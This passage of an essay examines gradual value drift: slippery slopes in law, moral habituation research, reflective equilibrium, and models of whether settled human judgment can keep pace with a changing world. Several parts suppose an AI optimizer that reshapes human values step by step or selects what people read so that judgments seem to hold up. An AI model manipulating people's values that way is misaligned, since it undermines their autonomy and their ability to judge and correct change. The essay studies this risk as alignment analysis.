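2. Armstrong 2 makes himself perfectly altruistic towards humans and begins to care more about animals.
3. Armstrong 3 sees no reason to value humans above animals, so he cares equally about all sentient creatures.
4. Armstrong 4 worries that nobody has defined sentience clearly, and includes all living things.
5. Armstrong 5 notices that viruses blur the boundary of life, and decides to value everything worthwhile, including art and beauty.
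6. Armstrong 6 reasons that anything may be beautiful to the right observer, and values everything.
7. Armstrong 7 is upset that animals eat one another and destroy valuable rocks. He decides to end all life and keep the remaining objects in permanent stasis.

Some of these steps use sorites reasoning. Armstrong 4 and Armstrong 5 find that a boundary is blurred and conclude that it doesn't count, which is like saying there is no difference between a heap and five grains. But a better logician might take other steps and end up somewhere just as strange. Armstrong mentions complete indifference as another possible end. He argues that people may trust the person they want to become to do the right things, but can't trust that person to want to become the right person next. Errors can build up over several rounds even when each self sincerely tries to improve, though Armstrong doesn't claim that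 any such slide is inevitable.

Roger Dearnaley applies the argument to a whole society. He assumes that people have already learned to make superintelligent AI want what humans want. Such AI would also give people powerful ways to change what humans want, through persuasion tailored to each person, new drugs, genetic engineering and devices connected to the brain. The AI would serve human values while helping to change them. Dearnaley compares this to fixing a weather vane to the front of a self-driving car and telling the car to go wherever the vane points.

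At each stage in Dearnaley's scenario, at least a majority of people endorse the next change after reflecting on it, but over many changes their values come to share almost nothing with ours. If we could see the whole path, we would reject everything after some early point, even once we fully understood the society at the end. Dearnaley's personal guess is that an outcome like this has a roughly 50 percent chance, though he allows that values might instead remain stable or move back and forth. He fears that they would wander at random in a space with very many dimensions, where, as with Pólya's walker, a return to the start is unlikely.

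One reader objected that an aligned superintelligence would know how poorly people understand their own wishes, and wouldn't just accept whatever they said they valued at the time. Dearnaley answered that he had already assumed a large research effort to discover what people really want. He said that research would have to include recent changes in their values, just as a company has to know what its customers want now, not what they wanted fifty years ago. If he is right, better research makes each approval better informed but doesn't protect the original values, because each round of research starts from the values people hold after the previous round.

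### Two slopes in law

Legislatures and courts provide more familiar examples because they approve changes one at a time. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, Eugene Volokh (2003) asks when a decision A that you find acceptable makes others more likely to bring about a decision B that you oppose. He describes many mechanisms, including **attitude-altering** slopes, which work by changing people's opinions, and **small change tolerance**, which does not require anyone's opinions to change.

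His example of small change tolerance is a ban on .50-calibre rifles. Few people own these rifles, and the ban alone would do little to reduce crime or restrict gun owners. Most voters would say they don't care. They have limited time for politics and prefer to use it on large proposals, so they ignore small ones or defer to politicians and newspapers they usually trust. Journalists have little interest in the sixth or seventh step of a long series. Anyone who fights hard over a minor ban risks looking like an extremist. A legislature might therefore pass five small restrictions in turn, even though voters would have fought the fifth if it had come first.

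Like the self-torturer, these voters may hold the same view of the final result throughout. But he earns $10,000 for each step, while they only avoid an argument. The mechanism also depends on who is willing to insist. In *Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes and the Desire to Avoid Seeming Extremist or Petty*, a later version of part of the article, Volokh notes that a law is easier to block when its opponents are the stubborn ones. He calls the slope "a plausible phenomenon, but far from a certain one". An optimizer that can keep submitting proposals with almost no effort, for as long as it runs, would make change more likely, because its opponents would have to keep winning.

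The history of electronic surveillance shows how a legal step can change attitudes. In 1979 the US Supreme Court ruled in Smith v. Maryland that police didn't need a warrant to use a pen register, a device that records the phone numbers a person dials. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress considered letting the government track people's email contacts and web browsing in a similar way. One side said this was just like a pen register, while the other said it revealed much more, such as what people were reading about. As Volokh points out, hardly anyone asked whether pen registers had been a good idea, even though Congress was free to decide that for itself.

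He thinks people often treat what the law allows as evidence of what is right. This can be a reasonable shortcut for people without time to work out a theory of police searches, but it also turns each legal change into a reason for the next. The Court had relied partly on telephone users knowing that the company recorded the numbers they called, for instance because they saw long-distance calls on their bills. That argument didn't fit the internet, but by 2001 it had dropped out of the debate. People had come to accept the permission as normal law and had forgotten one of the reasons for limiting it.

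A change can also make the next one look more moderate. Before any ban, people might choose between no ban, a ban on small handguns and a ban on all handguns, which looks extreme. Once the ban on small handguns is law, the options may be to keep it, ban all handguns or ban all firearms, and the ban on all handguns is now the compromise. Volokh cites an experiment in which people were more likely to pick a mid-range camera when the options also included an expensive one. A ban on all handguns can come to look moderate without anyone changing their mind about handguns, because people are comparing it with different options.

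### Which step should someone have refused?

A critic can argue that if the result is bad, something must have gone wrong on the way, so anyone who objects to the result should be able to say which step people should have refused, and by what rule.

For an unchanged judge, this demand has some force. Let v(k) be the overall value to the self-torturer of stopping at setting k, counting both money and pain. If his judgments fit a single scale, then

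v(1,000) − v(0) = [v(1) − v(0)] + [v(2) − v(1)] + … + [v(1,000) − v(999)]

He prefers 0 to 1,000, so the left side is negative. At least one term on the right must also be negative, which means at least one turn made him worse off, no matter how small the turns are.

In Elson's example, each turn brings money worth 5 units, and pain grows by about a third with every turn. The tenth turn adds about 4.3 units of pain, so it is worth taking. The eleventh adds about 5.8, more than the money is worth, so the person should stop at setting 10. By the sixteenth, she would rather never have started. But the eleventh turn reduces her total gain of more than 30 units by less than one, so the first mistake is also the hardest to notice.

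Real preferences are less exact than this. Elson argues that they leave a borderline zone where it is vague whether the next turn is worth taking. There is still a best place to stop, but either nobody can know where it is or there is no fact about its exact location. The person should stop somewhere in the zone, because stopping earlier clearly gives up worthwhile money and stopping later clearly goes too far. Any stopping place within the zone is as good as another, so she can just pick one.

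This is a good but incomplete answer to the critic. People can know that they should stop without knowing at exactly which step, so a regulator who picks an arbitrary point in the zone is not being unreasonable. But Elson admits that if an increase in current is truly imperceptible, it is hard to see why anyone should turn down $10,000 to avoid it. His answer also depends on clear judgments on both sides of the zone: the person knows that setting 2 is fine and setting 1,000 is terrible. A world that moves into unsettled territory may have no clearly terrible far side. People would pass from changes they could judge to changes they couldn't, without being able to tell that they had overshot.

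By the original Gandhi's standards, the sixth pill is the one to refuse, which answers the critic's question. But the answer is little use, because the man who has to refuse the pill no longer holds those standards, and by his current standards the pill is harmless. Even if a rule identifies a mistake in advance, the person applying it may not see it as a mistake.

Commenters on Armstrong's post disagreed about which of his selves had gone wrong. One chose the first step, because "more altruism" was too vague a goal to protect what he cared about. Another chose the last, because it was plainly wrong and the earlier steps had reasons behind them. A third imagined showing the list to a young AI as an example of what to avoid. The AI asks which step is the first forbidden one and what general rule forbids it. The human isn't clever enough to answer, so he asks the AI to make him a little smarter,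 and the AI asks him for a rule to tell which ways of doing that are safe.

Someone else suggested letting the first self and the last self argue, and accepting the change only if the first self is persuaded. This at least compares the two ends directly, which step-by-step approvals don't do. But another commenter asked whether hypnosis or clever manipulation would count as persuasion, and pointed out that people at the final stage might consider hypnosis an ethical and efficient way to communicate. So the two selves would need rules for a fair argument, and the change may also have altered their views of what is fair.

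### The objection from moral progress

All of these cases rely on the starting judge's verdict. A critic can ask why that verdict should matter, since people in the past would have rejected much of the present and were often wrong. Hugh LaFollette's *Living on a Slippery Slope* (2005) collects arguments against reforms that most people now regard as obvious improvements. In 1846 an American preacher argued against freeing enslaved people because a Black man might then become governor. In 1792 Thomas Taylor mocked women's rights by arguing that they would lead to rights for animals. Growing up in segregated Nashville, LaFollette heard white people warn that even small changes to the rules on buses and drinking fountains would end in mixed marriages.

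These examples are uncomfortable because the forecasts were often right. Virginia elected a Black governor in 1989, mixed marriages are common, and many people now believe that animals have rights. The forecasters saw where the steps were leading but misjudged whether the result would be bad. One of Volokh's own cases is similar. Critics had dismissed as "arrant nonsense" the claim that a hate crime law would lead to gay marriage. Then in 1999 the Vermont Supreme Court ruled that same-sex couples must receive the benefits of marriage, citing earlier laws against discrimination and in favour of adoption by same-sex parents. The earlier laws had helped lead to a result that many people welcome.

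LaFollette concludes that slippery slope arguments mainly defend the status quo by making people afraid of change, and that change is also how moral progress happens. A commenter on Armstrong's post made a related point about safeguards, arguing that if an AI may change someone's values only in ways the person's present self would accept all the way to the end, a committed racist will remain a racist forever.

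Armstrong replies that the last judge has no special authority either. He does not consider Armstrong 7's values any better for having developed from his own. He says he could probably be brought to accept any values under torture, so a process that starts with him and ends in approval is no evidence that the result is good. When an imaginary opponent objects that Armstrong 7 lies at the end of the path he would want to follow, he answers that he now knows where it leads and should want a different one.

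The torture example shows that later approval is evidence that a change was good only if people would have been less likely to approve had it been bad. Gandhi would approve of himself after a hundred pills whether or not they had improved him, because the pills produce the approval. His original judgment that murder is wrong also doesn't become unsettled just because a drug could remove it, since a settled judgment has to survive reflection and new information, not drugs.

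Abolition looks different on this test. Defenders of slavery made claims about what Black people could do, and anyone willing to look could find out that the claims were false. The preacher predicted that government would fall into the hands of ignorant men, and someone who shared only his concern for good government could have learned that he was wrong. When a change in values comes from correcting a factual error, the earlier judge's own standards support the later judgment, so there is little reason to keep the earlier one.

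This reply works for only part of moral progress. Some people changed their minds about slavery because they came to care about strangers, perhaps without learning any new fact. It is also hard to tell from the outside whether a conclusion looks absurd because it is wrong or because we haven't followed the argument. One of Armstrong's commenters thought that Armstrong 1 had no right to reject the final self before working through every step, because his own values might imply conclusions he would find even stranger. The objection therefore shows that the starting judge shouldn't have a veto, but it doesn't show that approval at each step justifies the result, because every step wins approval both in the processes that produced abolition and in those that produce a murderous Gandhi.

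Volokh offers a test for people who face such a choice without knowing which kind of process they are in. He observes that what some people call learning, others call desensitization. Suppose you oppose a broad market in human organs, and someone proposes a limited trial that might win the public over. He thinks you might still support the trial if you have reason to doubt your opposition and are fairly confident that whatever persuades your neighbours would persuade you too. This test works when the danger is that other people will be persuaded and you won't, but it fails when the trial can change you as well, since a pill that made everybody like organ markets would meet the second condition. You would also need some reason to think that the trial would leave you opposed to the market if the market turned out to be harmful.

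## Settled judgments and mere habituation

Learning and desensitization, as Volokh calls them, look alike from outside, because in both cases people stop objecting to something. Using the new situation as the baseline for the next step does no harm if people have come to judge it soundly, but if they have only got used to it, the new baseline hides an objection that nobody answered.

A judgment can be sound even if the values behind it have changed. In *1. Premise one*, part of a series on how AI might change what people value, Nora Ammann (2023) argues that people keep meeting situations they have never considered, and that taking a stance on something truly new requires them to change their values a little. Often the change refines a value they already hold. In one of her examples, Clara thinks honesty means not saying things she knows to be false, and later decides that it also rules out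 misleading people with true statements. She could have refined the idea differently, for instance by making room for white lies, and no fact she learned forced her choice. So two people can start with the same value and reach different judgments that are equally well founded.

### Considered judgments and reflective equilibrium

The philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known account of which moral judgments deserve trust. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he called them **considered judgments**, meaning those people make when the usual causes of error are absent. He set aside judgments people make hesitantly, while upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from a particular answer. A judge who owns shares in the defendant's company may be right about the case, but her verdict is poor evidence of how it should be decided.

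People can then look for principles that explain their considered judgments. When a principle and a judgment conflict, a person can revise either. Someone who thinks promises are binding may also think it right to miss a lunch appointment to save a drowning child, so she adds an exception to the principle. Someone else may find that his indifference to foreign famines conflicts with his belief that everyone's pain matters equally, and give up the indifference. The process ends when the person's principles and judgments fit together and she has no reason to revise either. Rawls called this state **reflective equilibrium**. In the wide version, the person must also have considered rival principles and the arguments for them.

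The philosopher Richard Brandt objected that making a set of prejudices consistent does not make them credible. His objection is especially serious for slow change, because people can stay close to equilibrium throughout by slightly adjusting their principles after each small change in the world. After a hundred pills, Gandhi may have coherent principles that do not forbid murder. To tell whether a judgment is settled, we also need to know what it would withstand and how the person came to hold it.

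### Five criteria

A settled judgment should first survive relevant information, including information about what the present situation replaced. The customers who approved fifty tins of white paint, each slightly darker than the last, would change their minds on seeing the first tin, so their approval was not a settled judgment.

A settled judgment should also stay the same when someone describes the choice differently. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One group read that the cautious programme would save 200 people, and 72 percent chose it. Another group read that 400 people would die under the same programme, and 22 percent chose it. Psychologists once grouped such framing effects with priming, in which barely noticeable cues supposedly shift people's judgments. According to The Experimental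 Philosophy Blog, there have since been spectacular failures to replicate priming research, while framing effects still look very solid.

A baseline is also a kind of framing. People may accept this year's traffic noise when they compare it with last year's, but object when they compare it with the level of thirty years ago. If their verdict depends on the year used for comparison, they have no settled judgment about the noise. In 2006, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a related check called the reversal test, in which people who oppose both more and less of something should be able to explain why the present amount is best. Residents who have merely got used to the noise will want it neither louder nor quieter this year, and will feel the same ten years later when the street is much louder.

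A third criterion is that the judgment survives open dissent. Objectors must be able to make their case without being punished for it, and most people must still hold the judgment after hearing them. *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change* (Nickel, 2025) describes a stricter account from Philip Kitcher, in which a set of values improves as it becomes more acceptable to dissenters in an ideal conversation, so lasting serious disagreement means a lack of progress. That seems too strict as a test of settled judgment, since one stubborn group could prevent everyone else from having one.

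Public behaviour is a poor guide to whether dissent has ended. When Scandinavians replaced the formal word for "you" with the informal one, some people who still valued hierarchy probably went along because they could no longer talk naturally otherwise. Nickel also warns against treating a society as if it changed as a whole. For many Black Americans, the contraceptive pill arrived alongside forced sterilization and helped to stigmatize their having children. Their values therefore changed differently from the usual story, in which Americans moved from valuing chastity to valuing sexual freedom, and a survey average would conceal the difference.

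The fourth criterion is that the judgment can guide action. People who have only got used to a practice know how to continue it, but they have no basis for deciding what to do when circumstances change. Someone with a settled judgment about the practice can also say what to do about a new variant, and whether to bring the practice back if it disappeared.

The last criterion concerns how the person's view changed. Ammann calls a change in values legitimate or illegitimate according to the process behind it, much as political philosophers call a government legitimate because of how it came to power and not because of its policies. She imagines three people who come to love jazz:

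- Daniel suspects that he is missing something. He spends weeks listening closely and going to concerts, and could stop at any time.
- Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion to make its members love it.
- Finley has no view of jazz until a recommendation algorithm supplies a stream of videos about it, and a few weeks later is obsessed.

Ammann asks how far each person directed the change, and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. By this standard Daniel's change is legitimate and Elsa's is not. Finley's falls in between. Nobody forced the videos on Finley, but the algorithm served the company's interests and may have exploited a weakness for compulsive viewing.

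Looking at how values changed avoids having to choose between the old values and the new ones. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a post by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew on Open for Debate, addresses that choice. Pettigrew had been deciding whether to adopt a child and knew that becoming a parent might change what he cared about. He proposes treating a person as a group of past, present and future selves and giving each self's values some weight, though he admits that this leaves the exact weights open. His method works for parenthood, but if every self had equal weight regardless of how it came about, a company could sway the decision by shaping what people's future selves value.

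One reader objected to Ammann that some good changes can't be interrupted, like crossing a hanging bridge where it is dangerous to stop halfway. She acknowledged the point and accepted that her criterion would forbid pressing a magic button that made everyone oppose war. She would rather miss some good changes than risk much worse ones. But her criterion also limits caution. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, she argues that AI systems should not prevent legitimate changes in values, which an optimizer tied to the values of one particular year might well do.

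A bad origin does not permanently disqualify a judgment. Elsa might leave the cult, listen to critics and other music, and find that she still loves jazz, in which case her view would have passed the other tests. How a judgment was formed matters most when somebody controls those tests. For example, an optimizer that selects what people read can make almost any judgment seem to hold up as they learn more.

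### Two changes in medical ethics

In 1961 Donald Oken reported that about 90 percent of the American doctors he surveyed preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. When Dennis Novack and colleagues repeated his questionnaire in the late 1970s, 97 percent preferred to tell them.

This change seems to meet all five criteria. Treatment had improved, so cancer was less often fatal, and as more doctors told their patients, they could see whether it caused the despair they had feared. The conclusion is the same whether one considers honesty, the patient's chance to put their affairs in order, or what one would want for oneself. Doctors and families in some countries still defend concealment, and American doctors have heard their arguments and still tell their patients. The judgment also guides doctors in unusual cases, since a doctor who believes that patients are entitled to know can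 also respect one who asks not to be told. The profession changed its mind largely through open argument, which any doctor could resist. A rule that still judged medical practice by the standards of 1961 would penalize doctors whenever they told patients they had cancer.

In vitro fertilization (IVF) is a less clear case. The first child conceived outside the body was born in 1978. The millions of healthy children born through IVF since then have answered early fears about harm, the Catholic Church still objects openly, and couples can refuse the treatment. But public approval depends on how IVF is described. In a 2024 Gallup poll, 82 percent of Americans called IVF morally acceptable, but only 49 percent said the same of destroying frozen embryos created by it. Clinics commonly create more embryos than they use. Some people who approve of IVF but not of destroying embryos may consistently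 want IVF without spare embryos, but clinics don't usually practise it that way.

Judgment also does not always guide action. In February 2024, Alabama's supreme court ruled that frozen embryos count as children under the state's wrongful death law. Several clinics stopped treatment, and within weeks the legislature gave providers legal immunity without deciding what an embryo is. Americans have a fairly settled judgment that infertile couples may use IVF, but not about the embryos left in the freezer. Resetting the baseline to a world with IVF would accept both the treatment and the leftover embryos, because a baseline is a whole state of the world, including the parts people have not judged.

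### Forgetting what used to be normal

The oldest of several lines of research on habituation is about fish. In a one-page essay in 1995, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described the "shifting baseline syndrome", in which each generation of fisheries scientists takes the stocks at the start of its career as normal and measures losses from there. By the time the next generation begins, the stocks have shrunk further, and the smaller stocks become the new normal. Pauly supported this with anecdotes, including one about a colleague's grandfather who was annoyed when bluefin tuna got caught in his nets, in waters where they had since become rare.

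Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues tested the idea in 2005 by interviewing 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California. Compared with the youngest fishers, the oldest named five times as many species and four times as many fishing sites as depleted. Old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day as young fishers had on theirs. Few of the young fishers realized that large fish had ever been common, although people who remembered them were still alive.

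Comparing best-ever catches exaggerates the decline somewhat, because older fishers have had more days on which to be lucky. That is unlikely to account for a 25-fold difference, and it does not explain why young fishers knew so little about the past. A stronger test compares memories with independent records. Sarah Papworth and colleagues argued in 2009 that diagnosing a shifting baseline requires evidence that the environment changed and that people's perceptions fit that evidence. They also distinguished generational amnesia, in which older people fail to pass on what they know, from personal amnesia, in which people forget conditions they once experienced.

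The fishers' case is mainly one of missing information. Their acceptance of an emptier sea fails the first criterion if they would object once they learned what used to live there, but the interviews did not test that. Generational amnesia is also the easiest kind of habituation to correct, since a logbook or a photograph can show younger fishers what they never saw.

Unusual weather can come to seem normal within a few years. Frances Moore, Nick Obradovich and colleagues (2019) analysed more than two billion Twitter posts written in the United States between 2014 and 2016. For each county and week, they counted posts about the weather and compared the temperature with that of earlier years. Unusual temperatures prompted more posts about the weather, but the effect faded when the same conditions returned year after year. People seemed to base their idea of normal weather on the weather of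 roughly two to eight years earlier. If they keep adjusting at that rate, temperatures could rise for decades without ever seeming very remarkable.

Moore and colleagues then measured how positive or negative the wording of posts was. Extreme temperatures still made people's posts more negative even after they had stopped commenting on the weather. If people had adapted, the bad mood should have faded too. This is useful evidence that silence isn't approval, but it is weak evidence about moral judgment, because people stop posting about familiar things for many reasons and nobody asked these users whether the climate was acceptable. Twitter users also aren't typical of the population, and the researchers inferred the slow process from differences between places and years in a short sample.

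### Approving wrongdoing that grows slowly

*When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) reports the experiment most directly relevant to moral habituation. Its result would be important evidence if it held up.

Volunteers looked at photographs of a jar of pennies and decided whether to approve an estimate of the money in it. To approve, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed the estimate was within 10 percent of the truth. The jar always held about $10. One group saw accurate estimates for ten rounds, then a jump to about $14. The other group's estimates rose by about 40 cents a round to the same $14. Both groups saw identical estimates in the last six rounds. In the first study, with 76 participants, the group that had seen a gradual rise approved 52 percent of those identical estimates, while the group that had seen a sudden jump approved 24 percent.

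Approvers earned 4 percent of any estimate they approved, but they risked a $5 fine in a random check of one round in ten. Approving a $14 estimate earned them 56 cents against an average fine of 50 cents, so money alone gave them little reason to do it. In another version, 65 participants earned money only for judging accuracy correctly, and the gap remained, 19 percent against 3 percent. When the volunteers had to make their own paid guesses after the inflated estimates, those who had seen a gradual rise guessed $11.14 on average and the others $10.23. That would suggest that part of the effect came from a change in how people saw the jar rather than in their standards of honesty.

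These numbers no longer deserve much weight. In February 2025, Bazerman wrote on Many Co-Authors, a site where Francesca Gino's collaborators report where their data came from, that a direct replication he took part in had not confirmed the result of one representative study, and that he no longer stood by the paper's claims. Gino had been involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and Bazerman had never had the raw data. *The Fraudulent Science of Success*, an article in The Atlantic, recounts that Harvard's internal investigation had by that time concluded that Gino committed research misconduct in four other papers. She has denied this.

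Habituation also doesn't explain one pattern in the published results. In the first study, the gradual group approved 26 percent of estimates in round 11 and 61 percent in round 12, although the two estimates differed by one cent. The failed replication doesn't rule out an effect of slow change on watchdogs, so the question is about as open as it was before 2009.

Studies disagree about whether gradual change leads people into dishonesty. Jacobs, in *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior*, presents four experiments as evidence against the popular picture of a gradual slide into corruption. But *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) reports six experiments in which gradual change was among the conditions that made people more likely to settle into continuous cheating. Even a resolution of this disagreement would concern people who profit from their own wrongdoing, whereas people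 who review an optimizer's steps are judging somebody else's actions and may gain nothing from them.

Better evidence of moral habituation comes from studies of false news. Daniel Effron and Medha Raj found in 2020 that people thought it less unethical to publish a false headline if they had seen it before, even when a label told them it was false. *Replicability and generalizability of the repeated exposure effect on moral condemnation* found the same effect with a larger and more recent set of headlines. It was a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the plan before the researchers collected any data. Since the headlines were the same whether or not people had seen them before, familiarity alone seems to have softened the judgment. The experiments show only that people condemn a familiar lie less than a new one, not that they would come to approve of a world full of lies.

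### When standards tighten

Through habituation, people may lower their standards as conditions get worse. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) found in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* that people raise their standards when conditions get better.

In the first of seven studies, 21 students looked at 1,000 dots ranging from very purple to very blue and decided whether each was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50 percent to 6 percent. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple, while those who saw a constant share did not. Students' judgments of whether computer-generated faces were threatening changed similarly when threatening faces became rare.

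In the seventh study, 84 students acted as members of an ethics review board and approved or rejected 240 proposals for experiments on people. Other people had already rated each proposal as ethical, unethical or ambiguous. One ambiguous proposal was to give volunteers a plant that caused itching and tell them that it relieved itching. At first, a third of the proposals were unethical. For half the students, this share then fell to about 4 percent, and they began to reject ambiguous proposals of a kind they had earlier approved.

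So these students' judgments drifted in the opposite direction to those of Pauly's scientists. A reviewer who judged as the students did would become harder to satisfy as an optimizer removed the worst problems, and might block harmless steps. But both groups may compare each new case with the ones they have recently seen. If so, standards should loosen when bad cases become common. When blue dots became more frequent in the fifth study, students did become less willing to call a dot blue. None of the experiments made unethical proposals more frequent, which would have been the closest test of moral habituation.

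Students changed their judgments about as much when blue dots became rare suddenly as when they became rare gradually. A limit on step size would therefore not have protected them, because their standards followed the recent mix of cases, however quickly it changed. Warning students that blue dots would become rarer didn't prevent the effect, and neither did asking them to be consistent, with a $10 prize for the most consistent.

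Not every such widening of a concept is a mistake. Someone who no longer faces assaults may have time to notice bullying, and be right to object to it. Levari and colleagues take no position on whether the widening of concepts such as abuse and prejudice in recent decades has been good or bad. In their ethics study, though, the students received no new reason to think worse of the itching plant. Their verdicts changed because the surrounding proposals had changed, so the verdicts fail the test of agreement across framings even if the stricter verdict was better.

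All the participants were Harvard students, and each made hundreds of quick decisions in a laboratory. Real review boards discuss a few proposals at length and can look up their past decisions. On its page *Prevalence-induced concept change*, the replication site FORRT lists the paper as a candidate for new laboratory tests and is still looking for collaborators.

The effect also depends on the task. Decades of research on visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage, show that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) tried to explain why rarity makes searchers more reluctant to report a target but made the students readier to call a dot blue. Much of the difference appears to come from feedback, since people tend to widen a concept when nobody tells them whether their answers are right. A luggage screener can open the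 bag to check, but a reviewer who has approved a new way of living has no comparable way to find out whether the judgment was right.

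## Whether judgments can settle as fast as the world changes

American doctors took about sixteen years to change their minds about telling patients they had cancer. If a new question of that size had come up every month, nearly 200 more would have arrived before they settled the first. So whether the range of settled judgments widens fast enough depends on how quickly people settle questions and how quickly new ones arise.

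### Two speeds

Suppose the world moves at speed v in one direction and the settled range widens at speed u in the same direction. The world starts at a distance m inside the edge of the range. This margin shrinks by v − u in each period, so the world enters unsettled territory after

m / (v − u)

periods. With a margin of 20 units, a world that moves 3 units per period and a range that widens by 1, that takes 10 periods. Doubling the margin gains only another 10, while slowing the world to 1.1 units per period gives people 200. If v is no greater than u, the world never leaves the range.

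When the world's change is accelerating, the margin can look safe for a while. Suppose the range still widens by 1 unit per period, but the world moves half a unit in the first period and a tenth of a unit more in each period after that. The margin grows for the first five periods, returns to 20 units after ten, and is gone after about 26.

This model treats u as a constant, but people may be able to judge a change only after living with it for some time L. The settled range then ends where the world was L ago, and the unsettled stretch has length v × L. If people can tolerate an unsettled stretch of at most c, the world can move no faster than

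v ≤ c / L

For example, if L is 15 years and one major new practice arrives each year, about 15 practices are unsettled at any time. A society that can cope with only five unsettled practices at once should take on only one every three years. Queueing theorists use the same relation, called Little's law, to work out how many customers are in a shop from how often they arrive and how long they stay.

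In this second model, the range of settled judgment widens exactly as fast as the world moves, but after a delay. If the world moves at a constant speed, it stays a fixed distance beyond that range. This is a much milder outcome than the first model's, but it doesn't hold if the world steadily accelerates. If the total distance travelled doubles every ten years and the delay L is 15 years, people have settled judgments about only 35 percent of the distance, and the unsettled distance keeps growing.

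L may also rise when questions pile up, because legislatures and voters have limited attention. Suppose a society can settle one major question a year on average, but questions arrive at random and take varying, random amounts of time to settle. In the simplest queueing model, a question then stays open for an average of 1/(1 − v) years, where v is the average number that arrive per year. That is 2 years when v is 0.5 and 10 years when v is 0.9. When v reaches 1, the backlog grows without limit.

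### Tracking a moving target

Rip van Winkle slept for 20 years and lost touch with the world. In *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*, Helmbold and Long (1994) asked how long someone like him could sleep without losing touch.

Each time the sleeper wakes, he meets a randomly drawn case, such as a possible action, and predicts whether it is appropriate in the current state of the world. He then learns the right answer and goes back to sleep. While he sleeps, the rule that determines the right answers may change a little. The drift rate Δ is the highest probability that the old and new rules disagree about a random case. The VC dimension d measures the complexity of the set of possible rules. It is the largest number of cases for which the rules can produce every combination of answers.

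Helmbold and Long's method forgets old examples and predicts with whichever rule disagrees least often with the recent ones. It keeps the chance of a mistake below ε as long as

Δ ≤ constant × ε² / (d · ln(1/ε))

For two common families of rules, they proved that no method can tolerate more drift than a constant times ε²/d, even with unlimited computing power. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) reports that Philip Long later removed the logarithm from the first bound. The two bounds now match up to a constant factor.

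The square comes from a trade-off between having too few examples and using outdated ones. If the learner uses the last m examples, the first problem adds an error of roughly d/m and the second adds roughly mΔ. The total is smallest when m is √(d/Δ), where it equals 2√(dΔ). Ignoring constants, if d is 10 and the rule changes on one case in 1,000 each round, the learner should use about the last 100 examples and will be wrong about 20 percent of the time. To halve that error, the rule would have to change a quarter as fast.

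Helmbold and Long use the example of a water truck on a dusty road to illustrate why no method can do much better. The truck is equally likely to be spraying or empty, and you predict whether randomly chosen points on the road are wet. Points ahead of the truck are dry. At the first point behind it you can only guess, but once you see whether that point is wet, you know whether the truck is spraying. If there are many trucks on many roads, you have to guess once for each. Somebody therefore has to look at new ground before anyone can judge it reliably.

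Like the model with a delay of L, these results link a steady drift to a steady error, and if the world moves twice as fast, the learner can pause for only half as long. But the assumptions favor the learner. It hears the right answer after every prediction, whereas nobody supplies right answers about embryos or willing slaves. The cases always come from the same distribution, though unsettled territory contains many cases that never came up before. The rules belong to a family of known complexity. An adversary chooses the rules but must fix the whole sequence in advance, so they can't depend on what the learner does.

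Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. Hanneke and colleagues give a method that works without knowing the drift rate by using the longest stretch of recent examples that some rule still fits well. *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) allows the mix of cases to drift too and some answers to be wrong. If an adversary picks the wrong answers, the unavoidable extra error is of order (dΔ)^(1/3), so halving it requires drift eight times slower. Random mistakes are less harmful in principle, but Ma and colleagues give strong evidence that fast algorithms for linear rules still need drift that slow. So if people's answers about new situations are unreliable, the world has to change more slowly for anyone to learn from them.

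### How long people have taken

The history of three moral questions gives a rough idea of L. The first is when a person counts as dead. Doctors used to declare people dead when their heart and breathing stopped, but by the 1960s a ventilator could keep a heart beating in a body whose brain had stopped working. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed declaring such patients dead, partly so that doctors could stop treatment and partly because the old definition complicated organ transplants. Kansas passed the first US law recognizing brain death in 1970. In 1981 a presidential commission recommended a uniform definition, which most states adopted, so official agreement took about 13 years.

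The public accepted the practice without fully understanding it. In 2004 Laura Siminoff and colleagues reported a survey of 1,351 people in Ohio. Of these, 98 percent had heard of brain death, but only a third knew that a brain-dead person is legally dead. When interviewers described a brain-dead patient, 86 percent called the patient dead, but 57 percent also called a patient in a coma dead, although that patient is legally alive.

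The law is also less settled than it seemed in 1981. In 2013 doctors in California declared 13-year-old Jahi McMath dead. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where the law allows religious objections to brain death, and she stayed on a ventilator until 2018. In 2023 a national committee revising the uniform definition suspended its work because its members could not agree.

People accepted IVF much faster. In August 1978, weeks after the first birth, about 60 percent of Americans told Gallup they favoured it. They had not yet lived with it, which suggests that people can quickly accept a new way to get something they have always wanted. Lawmakers took longer. Britain appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock in 1982, and Parliament passed a law on fertility treatment and embryo research in 1990, 12 years after the first birth. The status of spare embryos is still disputed.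 In 2024 the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, urged its members to use only fertility treatments consistent with an embryo's right to life.

Same-sex marriage became a practical question in the United States in 1993, when Hawaii's supreme court ruled that the state needed a compelling reason to refuse it. Gallup found 27 percent support in 1996, 53 percent in 2011 and 71 percent in 2022. The first majority came 18 years after the Hawaii ruling, but only seven years after Massachusetts began marrying same-sex couples and Americans could see the results. Dawn Baunach, a sociologist, found that most of the change between 1988 and 2010 came from people changing their minds. If it had depended on older generations dying, the shift would have taken much longer.

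But even this judgment is not entirely settled. Support among Republicans fell from 55 percent in 2022 to 41 percent in 2025, and overall support slipped to 68 percent.

The three cases took 13, 12 and 18 years to go from the first serious proposal or event to official agreement or majority support. If L is about 15 years and an optimizer makes such questions arise ten times as often, people would have to settle each one in 18 months to keep the backlog from growing.

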